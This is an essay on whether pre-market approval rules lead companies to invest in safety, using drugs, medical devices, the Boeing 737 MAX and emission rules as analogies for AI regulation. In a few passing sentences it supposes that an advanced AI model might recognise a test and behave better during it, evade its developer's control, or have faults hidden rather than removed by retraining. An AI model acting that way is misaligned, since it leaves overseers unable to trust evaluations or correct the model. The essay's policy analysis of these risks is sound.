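An approval rule also affects what companies choose to study. Trials of treatments for late-stage cancer can finish fairly soon, because researchers do not have to wait long to see whether patients live longer. Trials of early-stage treatments and prevention methods take longer. Budish, Roin and Williams found in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* that private research money was skewed away from these longer projects.

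*Do fixed patent terms distort innovation?* (2013) gives two possible reasons for companies to underinvest in drugs that need long trials. Companies may put too little value on distant profits, and a patent lasts a fixed number of years. Companies usually apply for the patent when they discover a compound, so each year of trials uses up a year of protection.

Suppose that two drugs would each earn $200 million a year under patent, that their maker discounts future income by 10% a year, and that the law restores no patent time. These figures are invented:

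| Drug | Years of protected sales | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Five years of trials | 15 | $0.94 billion |
| Fifteen years of trials | 5 | $0.18 billion |
| Fifteen years of trials, but protection starts at approval | 15 | $0.36 billion |

The long wait alone cuts the value from $0.94 billion to $0.36 billion. Some of that cut is reasonable, because patients also have to wait for the benefit. The lost patent time then halves what remains, for a reason unrelated to how many lives the drug would save.

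The three economists estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 alone lost 890,000 years of life because of underinvestment in longer-term drugs (Medical Xpress, 2015). Williams did not blame the companies, which were responding to their incentives, and observed that the public sector is more willing to pay for long projects.

Approval is only part of the cause, since doctors would need years to learn whether a method of prevention worked even if no law required a trial. But when a company can't sell until the trial ends, it also loses sales while it waits to learn whether the method works.

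Budish and his co-authors considered three remedies: subsidies for neglected research, changes to patents, and surrogate endpoints. A surrogate endpoint is an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, that is measured in place of the result that matters. Using one shortens the trial but can be misleading. The FDA has granted early approval to many cancer drugs based on such signs, and for most of the approved uses, later trials have not shown that patients live longer.

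### What longer trials of heart stents were worth

Researchers can test the effect of approval rules on private spending more precisely with devices than with drugs, because American and European device rules have differed and the FDA has relaxed its rules for some types of device but not others.

Grennan and Town (2020) used the first of these differences in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*. They studied coronary stents, small tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery, from 2004 to 2013. In the European Union, private organisations certified that a stent was safe. The FDA also required proof that it was effective, which often meant a large randomised trial. Grennan and Town compare the European requirements to the first two phases of drug testing and the FDA's extra requirements to the third.

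The rule led companies to produce much more evidence. Researchers had published a trial for 85% of the stents approved in the United States, but for 20% of those sold only in Europe. The published trials averaged 1,313 patients for the U.S.-approved stents and 280 for the Europe-only stents. If stents without a published trial are counted as having zero trial patients, the U.S.-approved stents had about twenty times as many patients per product.

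The rule can't explain the whole gap, because companies took their more promising stents to the United States and some European trials may have gone unpublished. Even so, most companies that sold only in Europe did not publish comparable evidence when no regulator asked for it. The industry estimated that a trial cost about $1.6 million a month.

As a result, American doctors had an average of 11 stents to choose from, while European doctors had 39. Stents that reached the United States arrived ten months later than in Europe.

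To judge the value of the evidence from the American stent trials, Grennan and Town looked at what European hospitals bought while the trials were under way. The hospitals' use of the stents being tested rose and became steadier over time, as it would if doctors were learning from the results. Their use of other stents showed neither change. Doctors seemed to learn almost nothing from everyday use, probably because nobody systematically recorded which stent each patient had received and how the patient fared.

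Grennan and Town then estimated how patients and companies would fare under different rules. Without any testing, only 12.5% of patients examined for narrowed arteries would receive a stent. The share was 24.0% with European testing and 27.9% with another year of American-style trials. Evidence from testing therefore made the market larger, so counting only what companies spend on tests leaves out a benefit to them.

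The best rule in the model required 16 to 17 more months of trials than Europe did. At $1.6 million a month, that is about $26 million for each stent. The extra trials would raise the combined gain to patients and companies by 6.3% if delay were their only drawback, or by 3.9% if their expense also kept some stents off the market. The actual American rule was statistically indistinguishable from the best one.

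Europe benefited from extra stent trials that the United States required and Europe did not. If the United States had dropped that requirement, the combined gain from stents in Europe would have fallen by 6.4%. Published AI safety tests could help buyers abroad in the same way, and other governments would then have less reason to require their own tests.

Both regions required evidence of safety, so the study measures the value of knowing how well a stent works and provides little evidence about the value of a safety standard. Better evidence about stents also doesn't necessarily mean better stents. The average quality of new stents in Europe stayed flat over the period, and patients gained mainly from having more kinds to choose from. In a post for LSE, Grennan and Town advised caution in applying their results beyond stents.

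### What happened when the FDA relaxed its rules

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025) studied what happened when the agency moved a type of device to a lower class.

| Class | What the company must usually do | Average cost to the company | Protection from lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| III, high risk | Win approval with clinical evidence | $75 million | Strong |
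| II, moderate risk | Show that the device is much like one already on sale | $24 million | Substantial in the 1990s, weaker now |
| I, low risk | Register its factory | Rogers gives no figure | None from FDA approval |

The costs come from a survey of 204 companies, most of them young, and cover everything they spent on dealing with the FDA.

Rogers compared each reclassified type with similar types whose rules had not changed. If patents rose by ten a year in the first group and by two in the second, he would attribute a rise of eight to the change of class. He found no sign that the two groups had been moving apart beforehand. The main results were as follows:

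| Outcome | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Up by at least 140% | Up 62%, but not statistically significant in his preferred comparison |
| New companies | Up 600% in FDA records, from a very low base | Up 72% in patent records |
| Price of procedures using the device | Little change | Down 32% |
| Serious injuries and deaths | No clear change, though hospitalisations may have risen | Hospitalisations down 61–71%, and deaths probably down too |
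| Chance that any patent that year stresses safety | No reliable change | Roughly doubled |

#### From Class III to Class II

Moving a device to Class II cut its maker's approval costs by about $51 million, from $75 million to $24 million. If approval costs count as safety investment, investment per device fell by two-thirds. But companies also submitted more devices. They had submitted about one new device a year for each type, and Rogers estimates that submissions rose by 140% to 337%, depending on the comparison group. At $24 million each, yearly approval spending per device type would go from $75 million to roughly $58 million to $105 million, so lower approval costs could have led companies to spend more on approval in total.

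Neither figure shows whether the devices became safer. Rogers had only 12 changes of this kind that the FDA made on its own initiative, and the effect on injuries was uncertain. Matthew Fiedler of the Brookings Institution, commenting on an earlier version in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, noted that the injury results pointed in different directions and were somewhat noisy. These results do not show that the expensive approval was useless or that dropping it was safe.

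Submissions rose by about 850% among the companies with the least FDA experience and by about 50% among those with the most. This is good evidence that the stricter rule had kept small or inexperienced companies out, as Tabarrok fears AI permits would.

#### From Class II to Class I

The second move is more surprising, because safety improved after the FDA stopped reviewing the devices. Rogers attributes this mainly to liability. A company with a Class II device could often defend itself in court by pointing out that it had followed the FDA's rules. Once the device moved to Class I, the company lost that defence and had more reason to prevent injuries.

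Two further results support his explanation. Large companies became much more likely to patent a safety improvement, while small companies, which can escape a large damages award through bankruptcy, responded less. When the FDA deregulated another group of devices in 2015, after their makers had already lost the legal defence, safety did not improve. If competition or lower costs had caused the earlier improvement, safety should have improved this time too.

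This is the most direct evidence here on whether a rule changes companies' work on safer products, and it counts against the approval rule. The Class II process seems to have done little to make devices safer, while giving companies some protection from lawsuits. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, had judged the process not enough to ensure safety. An AI law that combined a weak review with protection from lawsuits could have the same effect.

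The result may not apply to more dangerous products. The FDA chose these devices because they had caused few injuries, and ventilator tubing is a typical example. Rogers counted patents and reported injuries, not how much companies spent on safety.

The technology's age also mattered. Rogers estimates that moving a type of device from Class III to Class II does not increase the share of reported problems that are serious once that type is about 30 years old. For a move from Class II to Class I, the age is about 63. Lighter rules may increase the danger from younger devices, whose faults engineers are still discovering. These ages are rough, and for the move to Class I, the link with age was too imprecise to be sure of when harm was measured another way. But frontier AI is far younger than either age, so his results give little support for relying on liability alone for frontier AI.

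### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Drug and device companies paid for evidence because they could not sell without it, and AI developers would probably do the same. They would also have the same reason to prefer quick tests. Frontier developers replace their best models at least once a year, so the 16 extra months of trials that were best for stents would alone outlast the product. A developer would readily pay for a test of whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent, since the test might take only weeks. It would have less reason to pay for a study of how an AI agent's behaviour changes over two years of use. Regulators could accept an early indicator in place of the long study, but the cancer drugs show that such indicators can predict the final result poorly.

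Drugs and AI models are less comparable when it comes to testing. A drug has a fixed composition, so a trial of one batch is evidence about the next, whereas an AI model may keep changing after its test. Requiring a new approval for each change could become very expensive.

A drug also has a defined use. The company tests it for a specific disease at a specific dose, and may advertise only what it has proved. Doctors can prescribe the drug for something else, but they are trained and they see the patient. People use the same general-purpose AI model to write letters, diagnose illnesses and break into computers, and no trial can cover every use. A regulator could approve a model for certain uses only, but the regulator would then have to stop customers from using it for others.

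Drug regulators and companies also agree on how to test a drug. Companies give it to a randomly chosen group of patients and compare how many recover with and without it. There is no equally accepted way to test whether an AI model will evade its developer's control. Unlike a drug, an advanced model might recognise that it is being tested and behave better during the test.

Even an excellent trial provides little evidence about rare disasters. If none of 1,313 patients suffers a particular harm, researchers can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about 1 patient in 440. That is useful for a stent, which can hurt only the person who has it. For human extinction, Russell has suggested a standard of less than one chance in 100 million. To show with the same confidence that a system met that standard, a developer would need about 300 million independent trials without a failure.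 It might be able to run that many automated tests, but they would not cover situations the testers had failed to imagine.

Drug companies also have patents and protected trial data, which let them recover the cost of their trials before others can copy the product. An AI developer can keep its model's files secret, but its rivals can copy any test method it publishes. If a law copied the FDA's requirements without comparable protection, AI developers would have less reason to pay for new test methods than drug companies have to pay for trials.

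Approval suits AI better than medicine in one respect, because a faulty model is easier to fix than a dangerous drug. When a trial shows that a drug is dangerous, its maker can rarely fix the compound and usually has to limit its use or abandon it. An AI developer that finds a fault can retrain the model and repeat the test within days. Money spent on proving safety could therefore improve safety more directly in AI than in medicine, provided that the test finds the fault and retraining removes it instead of hiding it.

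## What aviation certification shows

On American domestic jet flights, a passenger's risk of death fell from 1 in 2.5 million flights in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. Flying may be this safe because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) forbids the sale of a new type of airliner until its manufacturer has shown that the design is safe, or because companies lose customers when their aircraft crash and so would pay for safety even without the rule. Aviation supports an approval rule for AI if the first explanation is right, but otherwise well-informed customers may be enough to make AI developers pay for safety.

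### How a new airliner wins approval

Certification has seven phases, according to the FAA's *How it Works* (2026):

1. The manufacturer presents its design and applies for a type certificate, which approves the design, and a production certificate, which approves the manufacturing.
2. The FAA decides which rules the aircraft must meet and writes special conditions for unusual features.
3. The manufacturer proposes a way to show that it meets each rule, such as a test, a calculation or a simulation, and the FAA judges whether the method is sound.
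4. The FAA audits the factory.
5. The manufacturer tests the aircraft on the ground and in the air and corrects the faults it finds, while the FAA inspects prototypes and oversees the flight tests.
6. The FAA issues the type certificate.
7. The FAA issues the production certificate once the manufacturer shows that it can build every aircraft to the approved design.

Salvador adapted these steps for his AI plan. The company bears the burden of proof throughout. Under the federal rules that CustomsMobile reproduces, an applicant must submit the design, along with test reports and calculations showing that it meets the requirements. After the aircraft enters service, the FAA can still order airlines and manufacturers to inspect, repair or redesign parts, and it can ground every aircraft of a given type.

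According to the reference article *Certification of Aircraft, Design and Production*, a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour, and no single fault may cause one. Flight tests alone could not prove that a system meets this limit. Proving it with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophe, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously.

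Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of individual parts. Suppose a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours. Two independent sensors would both fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours, ten times better than the standard requires. If one sensor's failure could cause a catastrophe by itself, the risk would be 10,000 times too high. The standard therefore leads manufacturers to pay for backup parts as well as evidence, whereas a drug trial produces evidence without changing the drug.

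The FAA says that certifying a new aircraft type takes five to nine years, and that certifying a changed version of an existing one usually takes three to five. Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX in January 2012 and received it in March 2017. The FAA's account doesn't include the cost. To illustrate with invented figures, 1,000 engineers costing $200,000 a year each would cost $1 billion over five years. But Boeing would have needed many of the same tests and calculations to build an aircraft that flew well, so even its own accounts might not show how much the rule added to its spending.

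The FAA's certification service has about 1,300 specialists for nearly all American civil aircraft, engines and propellers. It therefore authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to carry out checks on its behalf, and Congress has repeatedly told it to delegate more. The FAA argues that delegation multiplies the expertise available and that it has never let companies certify themselves. Delegation also makes companies pay for some of the inspection, but the inspectors then depend on those companies for their salaries and careers.

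### Whether passengers and investors punish unsafe companies

If pressure from customers made airlines safe, an airline should lose a lot of business after a crash. *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) tested this using share prices and passenger numbers, and *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991) reviewed the results along with later research. The 1988 study covered 74 fatal accidents from 1962 to 1985. After the 62 accidents with passengers on board, the airline's shares fell by an average of 1.3% on the first trading day and 1.5% over two days, a loss of about $12 million in 1990 dollars.

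Accidents had almost no estimated effect on demand before 1978, when Congress ended government control of fares and routes. After the 13 later accidents studied, the airlines involved lost an estimated 10–15% of one month's traffic, spread over four months. That implies an average revenue loss of more than $100 million, but the estimate is very uncertain and hard to reconcile with the much smaller fall in the airlines' share value.

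Borenstein and Zimmerman concluded that the share losses were quite small compared with a crash's total cost to society. If a crash kills 100 people and we assume each life is worth $2 million, the deaths alone cost about 17 times the airline's $12 million loss.

Mitchell and Maloney (1989), as Rose explains, grouped crashes by whether the airline was to blame. After 34 crashes from 1964 to 1987 that involved pilot error, the airline's shares fell by 1.6% in one day and 2.3% in two, a loss of $22–31 million. Higher insurance premiums accounted for about $10 million of this. After 22 crashes in which the airline was not at fault, its shares fell about half as far. Mitchell and Maloney concluded that investors punish only airlines that are to blame, but the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. In *Market forces and airline safety*, Scheraga and Ornstein doubted that share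 losses give airlines a direct reason to improve safety, because they thought the price movements reflected short-term trading.

Manufacturers can lose more, though perhaps because of the regulator. *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety* (Chalk, 1987) estimated that they lost an average of $21.3 million after a fatal crash that raised doubts about the aircraft's structure, and attributed part of the loss to market forces. But one accident may have had a large effect on this average. After a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in May 1979, killing 273 people, its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, lost about 10% of its market value in four days. It lost another 10% when the FAA withdrew the DC-10's certificate, which grounded the fleet.

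After another DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, the manufacturer's shares moved with the market. About a third of the passengers who would normally have chosen a DC-10 avoided it in the first two weeks, but bookings had nearly recovered eight weeks after the crash. Rose suggests that investors in 1979 may have reacted more to the FAA than to the damage to the manufacturer's reputation.

These studies cannot rule out a strong effect of reputation. Rose points out that travellers who already expect an occasional crash have no reason to change their minds when one happens. Airlines might also be careful because they know customers would stop flying with a truly reckless one. But the economist Ian Savage notes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, although it may matter to passengers more than any other feature of a flight.

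#### What happened when the rules changed

The end of fare and route controls in 1978 tested whether price competition would make airlines neglect safety. The established airlines' accident rate fell 54% between 1970–78 and 1979–85. The Heritage Foundation's *Airline Safety* credits market incentives, arguing that "no one makes money by putting passengers in danger", but acknowledges that the safety rules stayed in place. The record therefore shows that airlines could compete on price without becoming less safe while those rules applied, but it doesn't show that the rules were unnecessary.

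Small commuter airlines provide a better test of regulation. In the late 1970s the FAA tightened its rules on their pilots, training, maintenance and equipment, and their passenger death rate then fell by more than half. Rose thinks the new rules had a dramatic effect. But larger airlines also became much safer over the same period, so commuter airlines might have improved anyway. Commuter airlines in the network of Allegheny, a larger airline, already matched the safety record of the big jets in 1970–80. Allegheny may have enforced some of the safety standards that a regulator otherwise would, to protect its own name.

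Profits also seem to affect airline safety. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared profits and accidents at 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating margin (profit as a share of sales) was 7.6 percentage points higher, its accident rate the next year was 7.4% lower. For a typical airline in the 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline's more profitable years with its less profitable ones, so it probably doesn't exist just because good managers produce both profits and safety.

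The effect seemed strongest at the smaller airlines and was unclear at the largest. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money or may face closer FAA inspection. A costly rule could therefore make a small company less safe unless the rule's direct benefits outweighed this effect. A later study of 133 airlines, described in BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, complicates this result. It found that airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. The danger may be greatest when managers are close to a financial target and can reach it by cutting back slightly on safety.

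Rose measured safety mainly by accidents because adequate data on airlines' safety investment did not exist. Every large airliner needs a certificate, so researchers cannot compare Boeing and Airbus with uncertified manufacturers. Aviation provides good evidence that customers alone give companies a weak incentive to invest in safety, but only indirect evidence of how much certification increases safety research.

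### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing designed the 737 MAX to compete with the Airbus A320neo. The MAX was a new version of an aircraft that the FAA had first certified in 1967. Its larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be pointing too steeply upwards. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two sensors for this angle.

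The fullest official account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

The FAA had authorised some Boeing employees to check on its behalf that the aircraft's systems met the rules. In 2013 one of them agreed with a Boeing plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, which would avoid closer FAA review and extra pilot training. In 2016 an employee in this role raised concerns inside Boeing about false sensor readings and MCAS switching on repeatedly. Nobody passed these concerns to the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design enough to remove the danger.

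Boeing also did not tell the FAA that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS switched on in a simulator, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing had no legal duty to disclose the test. It also concealed that the warning meant to show when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft.

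The FAA knew about MCAS and had tested it in flight, but most pilots did not know it existed. Boeing had not classified it as critical to safety, because it expected pilots to correct any malfunction. That assumption probably explains how the design passed despite the rule against catastrophic single faults, since a false reading would not be catastrophic if pilots could always recover.

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A false sensor reading had caused MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, to push the nose down more than 20 times. The same kind of failure brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing 157 more people, for a total of 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so. The aircraft had still not returned to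 service when the House Transportation Committee published its findings 18 months later.

Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, described the cost to Boeing only as "billions of dollars in losses". Russell puts the total at about $80 billion, according to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), a summary that does not divide the figure into compensation, repairs and lost sales.

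#### Evasion or capture

Russell argues that Boeing bypassed certification to get the aircraft to market quickly, and he blames deregulation for the United States then losing its lead in commercial aviation to Airbus. He is right that Boeing avoided scrutiny that could have saved it a great deal of money. But the aircraft did go through certification, which took five years, and both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the process had followed the rules.

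A large bill after a disaster also doesn't prove that evasion looked expensive beforehand. Suppose, with an invented probability and redesign cost, that Boeing's managers had seen a 1% chance of losing $80 billion. The expected loss would have been $0.8 billion, so they could have rejected a $1 billion redesign as poor value. A heavy penalty may therefore not deter a company that underestimates its risks. The loss also came partly from the grounding and from customers and victims, so it doesn't show how much certification contributed. Russell used the case to argue for stronger liability.

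Sceptics see the FAA as a captured regulator, one that serves the industry it should control. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure used the same term and described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own safety experts at Boeing's request. In a draft survey of the agency's aviation safety staff, 49% of respondents did not expect managers to deal with safety concerns, and 43% thought the FAA delegated too much. The FAA's *Airworthiness Certification* page described the MAX's design changes as "minor" in April 2020 and as "major" in its July 2025 version.

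Capture explains only part of the failure, because even a fully independent regulator could have missed a test result that Boeing withheld. More government engineers would help with capture, but addressing concealment requires a duty to disclose test results and protection for employees who report problems. Since September 2022 the FAA has required companies to investigate and report any interference with employees who act on the agency's behalf, and those employees may speak to the agency at any time. Letting each country's regulator make its own decisions may be another safeguard, since regulators abroad were able to ground the MAX before the FAA did.

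The case also shows how an approval rule can misdirect investment. Boeing had a reason to keep an old design and make the changes look small, because regulators usually approve a changed version years sooner than a new type. If an AI law required less review for updates than for new models, developers would have a similar reason to call a new model an update.

### What public bodies supply

After the Lion Air crash, Indonesian investigators found that a mechanic had installed the faulty sensor, a refurbished part, the day before. The photographs meant to document the repair showed a different aircraft. The investigators also found that MCAS had malfunctioned on the previous flight, and that a third pilot in the cockpit had worked out how to disable it. The captain did not record this solution in the log, so the next crew did not know about it.

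Boeing, the airline and the companies that supplied and fitted the sensor each had a reason to blame someone else. A public investigator has less reason to, and can publish its findings for every manufacturer to use. No single company would pay for all of this work, because its rivals would get much of the benefit.

Public accident records can also show whether companies are cutting back on safety. Two economists, Oster and Zorn, classified accidents by cause using files from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents. They found that accidents due to equipment failure fell by 71% after 1978, more than accidents overall. This is evidence against the fear that airlines facing price competition had neglected maintenance.

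Reports of near misses provide more data than crashes do. In the early 1980s the airlines that Rose studied had about 3 accidents and reported 87 incidents per million departures. But the reports are less reliable, because a careful airline may report more of its mistakes than a careless one. Reported incidents were also extremely rare on international flights, and Rose suspects that under-reporting was part of the reason. A regulator that punished airlines for the number of reports they filed would discourage honest reporting. NASA runs a confidential scheme that lets pilots report problems, including their own errors. NASA also does aeronautical research that competing manufacturers can use.

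### Why AI would be harder to certify

AI developers have far fewer serious accidents to learn from, and the usual calculations may not work. Two copies of an AI model will probably make the same mistake at the same time, unlike two independent sensors. Even models from different companies may share faults if they were trained on similar data. Will Hunt, then an analyst at Georgetown University, wrote in Fortune in 2020 that aircraft certification tries to account for every possible input and output, but many AI models respond differently to very small changes in input. He concluded that regulators would need new technical research before they could write suitable standards.

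Hunt also found that the lack of standards was holding back investment. Aviation companies expected rules on AI but did not know what those rules would require, so most were reluctant to build products that might later fail to comply. Clear rules might lead these companies to spend more. This argument is weaker for a chatbot developer, which can sell its product without a certificate while it waits for the rules.

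The cause of an AI accident may be harder to establish too. A developer can record everything an AI agent does, as a flight recorder does for an aircraft, but engineers often cannot explain why the model chose a particular action. Indonesian investigators could trace the Lion Air crash to a sensor and a known piece of software, yet they still took a year to publish their final findings, and a frontier developer might replace its model in that time.

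AI failures can also spread faster than aircraft failures. A faulty sensor affects one aircraft at a time, and the MAX carried passengers for 17 months before its first fatal crash. If someone publishes a way around an AI model's safeguards, people can use it against every copy on the same day. A developer can correct all the copies on its own computers at once, far faster than airlines can repair a fleet, but it cannot correct copies that users have downloaded.

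## What pollution rules did to company research

Aircraft makers mostly have to meet standards that engineers already know how to meet. Some dangers of AI have no known remedy, so an approval rule could make systems with those dangers safe to release only if companies invented one. Lawmakers have tried to force companies to invent pollution controls by setting standards that existing technology cannot meet, an approach called technology forcing. Studies of pollution rules help to show whether a binding standard leads companies to do new research or only to spend money on compliance.

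### The catalytic converter

In 1961 carmakers voluntarily fitted cars sold in California with a device that reduced fumes escaping from the engine, but they made little effort to develop other devices. When California set emission limits in 1966, carmakers met them by modifying their engines, according to *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007).

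The US Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 went well beyond what carmakers knew how to do. They required cuts of 90% in three pollutants:

| Pollutant | Limit in grams per mile | Original deadline | What Congress decided in 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) | 0.41 | 1975 | Delay to 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | Delay to 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | Delay to 1981 and a weaker limit of 1.0 |

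Lee Iacocca and other car executives warned that the cuts "could prevent continued production of automobiles". The industry fought the deadlines, and in 1973 the government set easier, intermediate limits for 1975 cars.

Even the intermediate limits led to new technology. Carmakers began to fit catalytic converters, which use a chemical reaction to clean the exhaust. Ford and General Motors developed different converter designs, while Honda and Chrysler tried new engines instead. In 1981 carmakers introduced an electronically controlled converter that treats all three pollutants. Carmakers had at first resisted converters, and Lee and colleagues credit the limit on nitrogen oxides with forcing them to stop relying on engine changes alone. By about 2000, new cars had devices that could cut all three pollutants by more than 95%.

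Much of the money went on equipment. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that cutting emissions by 90% added about $746 to the cost of each car. If carmakers sold 10 million cars a year, that would be about $7.5 billion a year, and counting it all as research would greatly exaggerate the law's effect on invention. But this spending did make each car cleaner, which spending on paperwork would not have done. In AI, a larger share of the spending might go on research, because a developer can often add a new safeguard to every copy of a model at little extra cost.

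### What the car patents show

Lee and colleagues found 2,098 successful patent applications for car emission controls from 1970 to 1998. They searched by keyword and by patent class, then read the abstracts to remove unrelated inventions, such as catalysts for power stations. The yearly number rose sharply in the early 1970s and began to fall in the middle of the decade. It stayed below 50 until the late 1980s, then rose again as California and Congress prepared stricter limits.

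Lee and colleagues also used the cost of emission-control devices as a measure of how strict the rules were, and tested whether companies patented more the year after that cost was higher. The link was positive and statistically significant only in 1970–73 and 1990–93, around or just after the two most demanding laws passed. The increase in patents associated with each unit of cost was about 20 times as large in the first period as in the second. They concluded that stricter standards produce more invention.

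The timing is better evidence for this than the size of the effect. The study assumed that device costs stayed the same from 1970 to 1972, so the estimate for the early 1970s rests on very little variation in cost. When converters raised costs in 1975, the study found no significant link between costs and patents. It also had no unregulated carmakers to show what would have happened without the law.

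The fall in patents after the mid-1970s has at least two possible explanations. Companies may have put less effort into research once they saw that the deadlines could slip. The fall may also partly reflect their success, since Lee and colleagues think that the industry had probably developed the advanced converter by then but doubted that it could perfect it in time.

The law also encouraged invention at companies it did not regulate, by creating customers for their work. Suppliers such as Corning and Engelhard averaged 37 emission-control patents a year, compared with 31 for the carmakers. American companies temporarily became more inventive than their foreign rivals in emission control, according to the published version of the study, *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation* (2011).

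### Whether rules pay for themselves

In 1991 Michael Porter of Harvard Business School suggested that strict environmental rules could help a country's companies by making them innovate. In *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995), Porter and van der Linde argued that well-designed standards can lead to "innovation offsets", which are gains from new methods or products that make up for the cost of complying.

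This idea became known as the Porter hypothesis. Jaffe and Palmer (1997) separated several versions of it in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation*. In the weak form, rules lead companies to do more of certain kinds of innovation. In the strong form, rules also raise profits, because companies overlook good ideas until a rule forces them to look. In the narrow form, rules encourage innovation if they set a result and let companies choose how to reach it.

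The case for approval rules in AI needs only the weak form of Porter's hypothesis, that regulation leads companies to innovate, because a developer might do much more safety research and still earn less than before. The strong form, that the gains from innovation exceed the cost of complying, would make the rules easier to accept, but Porter's critics thought those gains were tiny. The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?* summarises the dispute and reports that Americans spent $102 billion on pollution control in 1992, while the estimated offsets were less than $2 billion.

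#### Research spending rose, but patents did not

Jaffe and Palmer tested whether American manufacturing industries did more research after their pollution-control costs rose. They followed about two dozen industries from the mid-1970s to 1991 and compared each industry with itself over time. This avoids a problem with simple comparisons between industries, which made regulation look harmful to research because high-tech industries do a lot of research and have relatively low pollution costs.

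When an industry's compliance costs rose by 10%, its research spending rose the next year by about 1.5% on average, or $15 million for an industry with a $1 billion research budget. The results varied widely. About a third of the industries showed a clear increase, and one, fabricated metal products, showed a clear decrease.

Jaffe and Palmer found no detectable effect on patents. The extra research may have produced little, but their patent data were also poor. The patent office sorted inventions by technology, so a fuel-injection controller invented by General Motors would probably have counted as an electronics patent. The cost data also covered only factory pollution, not car emissions. The study therefore does not contradict the history of the catalytic converter.

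The cost data can also make a strict rule look mild, because an industry that finds a cheap way to obey it will report low costs. AI researchers would face the same problem if they used compliance spending to measure how strict an approval rule was.

#### Where the extra research comes from

A company can pay for new research by cutting other research. Kneller and Manderson (2010) studied British manufacturing from 2000 to 2006 and found that pressure to reduce pollution increased environmental research but not total research. They warned that the environmental research might have displaced more productive work.

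For AI safety, the consequences depend on what the company cuts. If a frontier developer moves 100 engineers from making its models more capable to making them safer, its total research budget does not change but its safety investment rises. Critics of regulation would see the lost progress as a drawback, while people who think AI is advancing too fast might welcome it. But if the engineers come from other safety work, safety investment does not rise.

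More recent work supports the weak form overall. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (2024) combined the results of 58 papers and found that environmental regulation generally increased green innovation. It also found support for the narrow form, that flexible rules can foster innovation. But few of the measures in this field match safety investment. For example, Herzer (2025), in *Environmental Policy and Environmental R&D in the Private Sector*, points out that one earlier study recorded whether companies had a budget for environmental research but not how large it was.

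### The European carbon market

The European Union's carbon market is a better test because similar companies faced different rules. Since 2005, large power stations and factories have had to hand in a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Companies can trade the permits, so the system works more like a tax on emissions than an approval rule.

The system covers only large sites, such as power plants above a certain capacity. Two companies of the same size can therefore face different rules if one has a plant just above the threshold and the other has one just below it.

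Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016), in *Environmental policy and directed technological change*, used this difference. They identified 5,568 regulated companies in 18 countries and matched 3,428 of them with one or more unregulated companies in the same country and industry that had similar age, sales and patent history. They then compared how each group's patenting changed between 2000–04 and 2005–09, counting applications to the European Patent Office, which has a special category for low-carbon technologies.

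| Estimated effect of the carbon market, 2005–09 | 3,428 matched companies | All 5,568 regulated companies |
|---|---|---|
| Extra low-carbon patents | 84 | 183 |
| Increase in these companies' low-carbon patents | 36.2% | 9.1% |
| Increase in their other patents | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Increase in all low-carbon patents at the office | 0.4% | 0.8% |

The 36.2% figure has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 20.2% to 69.0%. The column for all regulated companies is also accurate only if the result for the matched companies applies to the rest. The percentage in that column is much lower because the method attributes at most two extra patents per company to the carbon market, and some of the unmatched companies already filed many.

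Low-carbon research did not seem to displace other inventions, since other patents also rose slightly. This is more encouraging than the British result, although patents are not the same as research spending.

The carbon market had a small effect on technology as a whole. Low-carbon patents surged across Europe after 2005, but Calel and Dechezleprêtre attribute only about 2% of the surge to the market. They also found no convincing effect on the patents of 12,000 companies likely to sell technology to the regulated companies or buy it from them. The carbon market therefore did not draw in suppliers as the American car rules had.

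One likely reason is that companies had an easier way to comply. Permits cost only about €10 a tonne on average from 2005 to 2009, and power companies could cut emissions by running gas plants more and coal plants less. This switch probably accounted for most of the early cuts. In the United States, a similar trading system for sulphur dioxide replaced older rules in 1995. Many power plants complied by burning coal with less sulphur, and patents for sulphur controls fell steeply.

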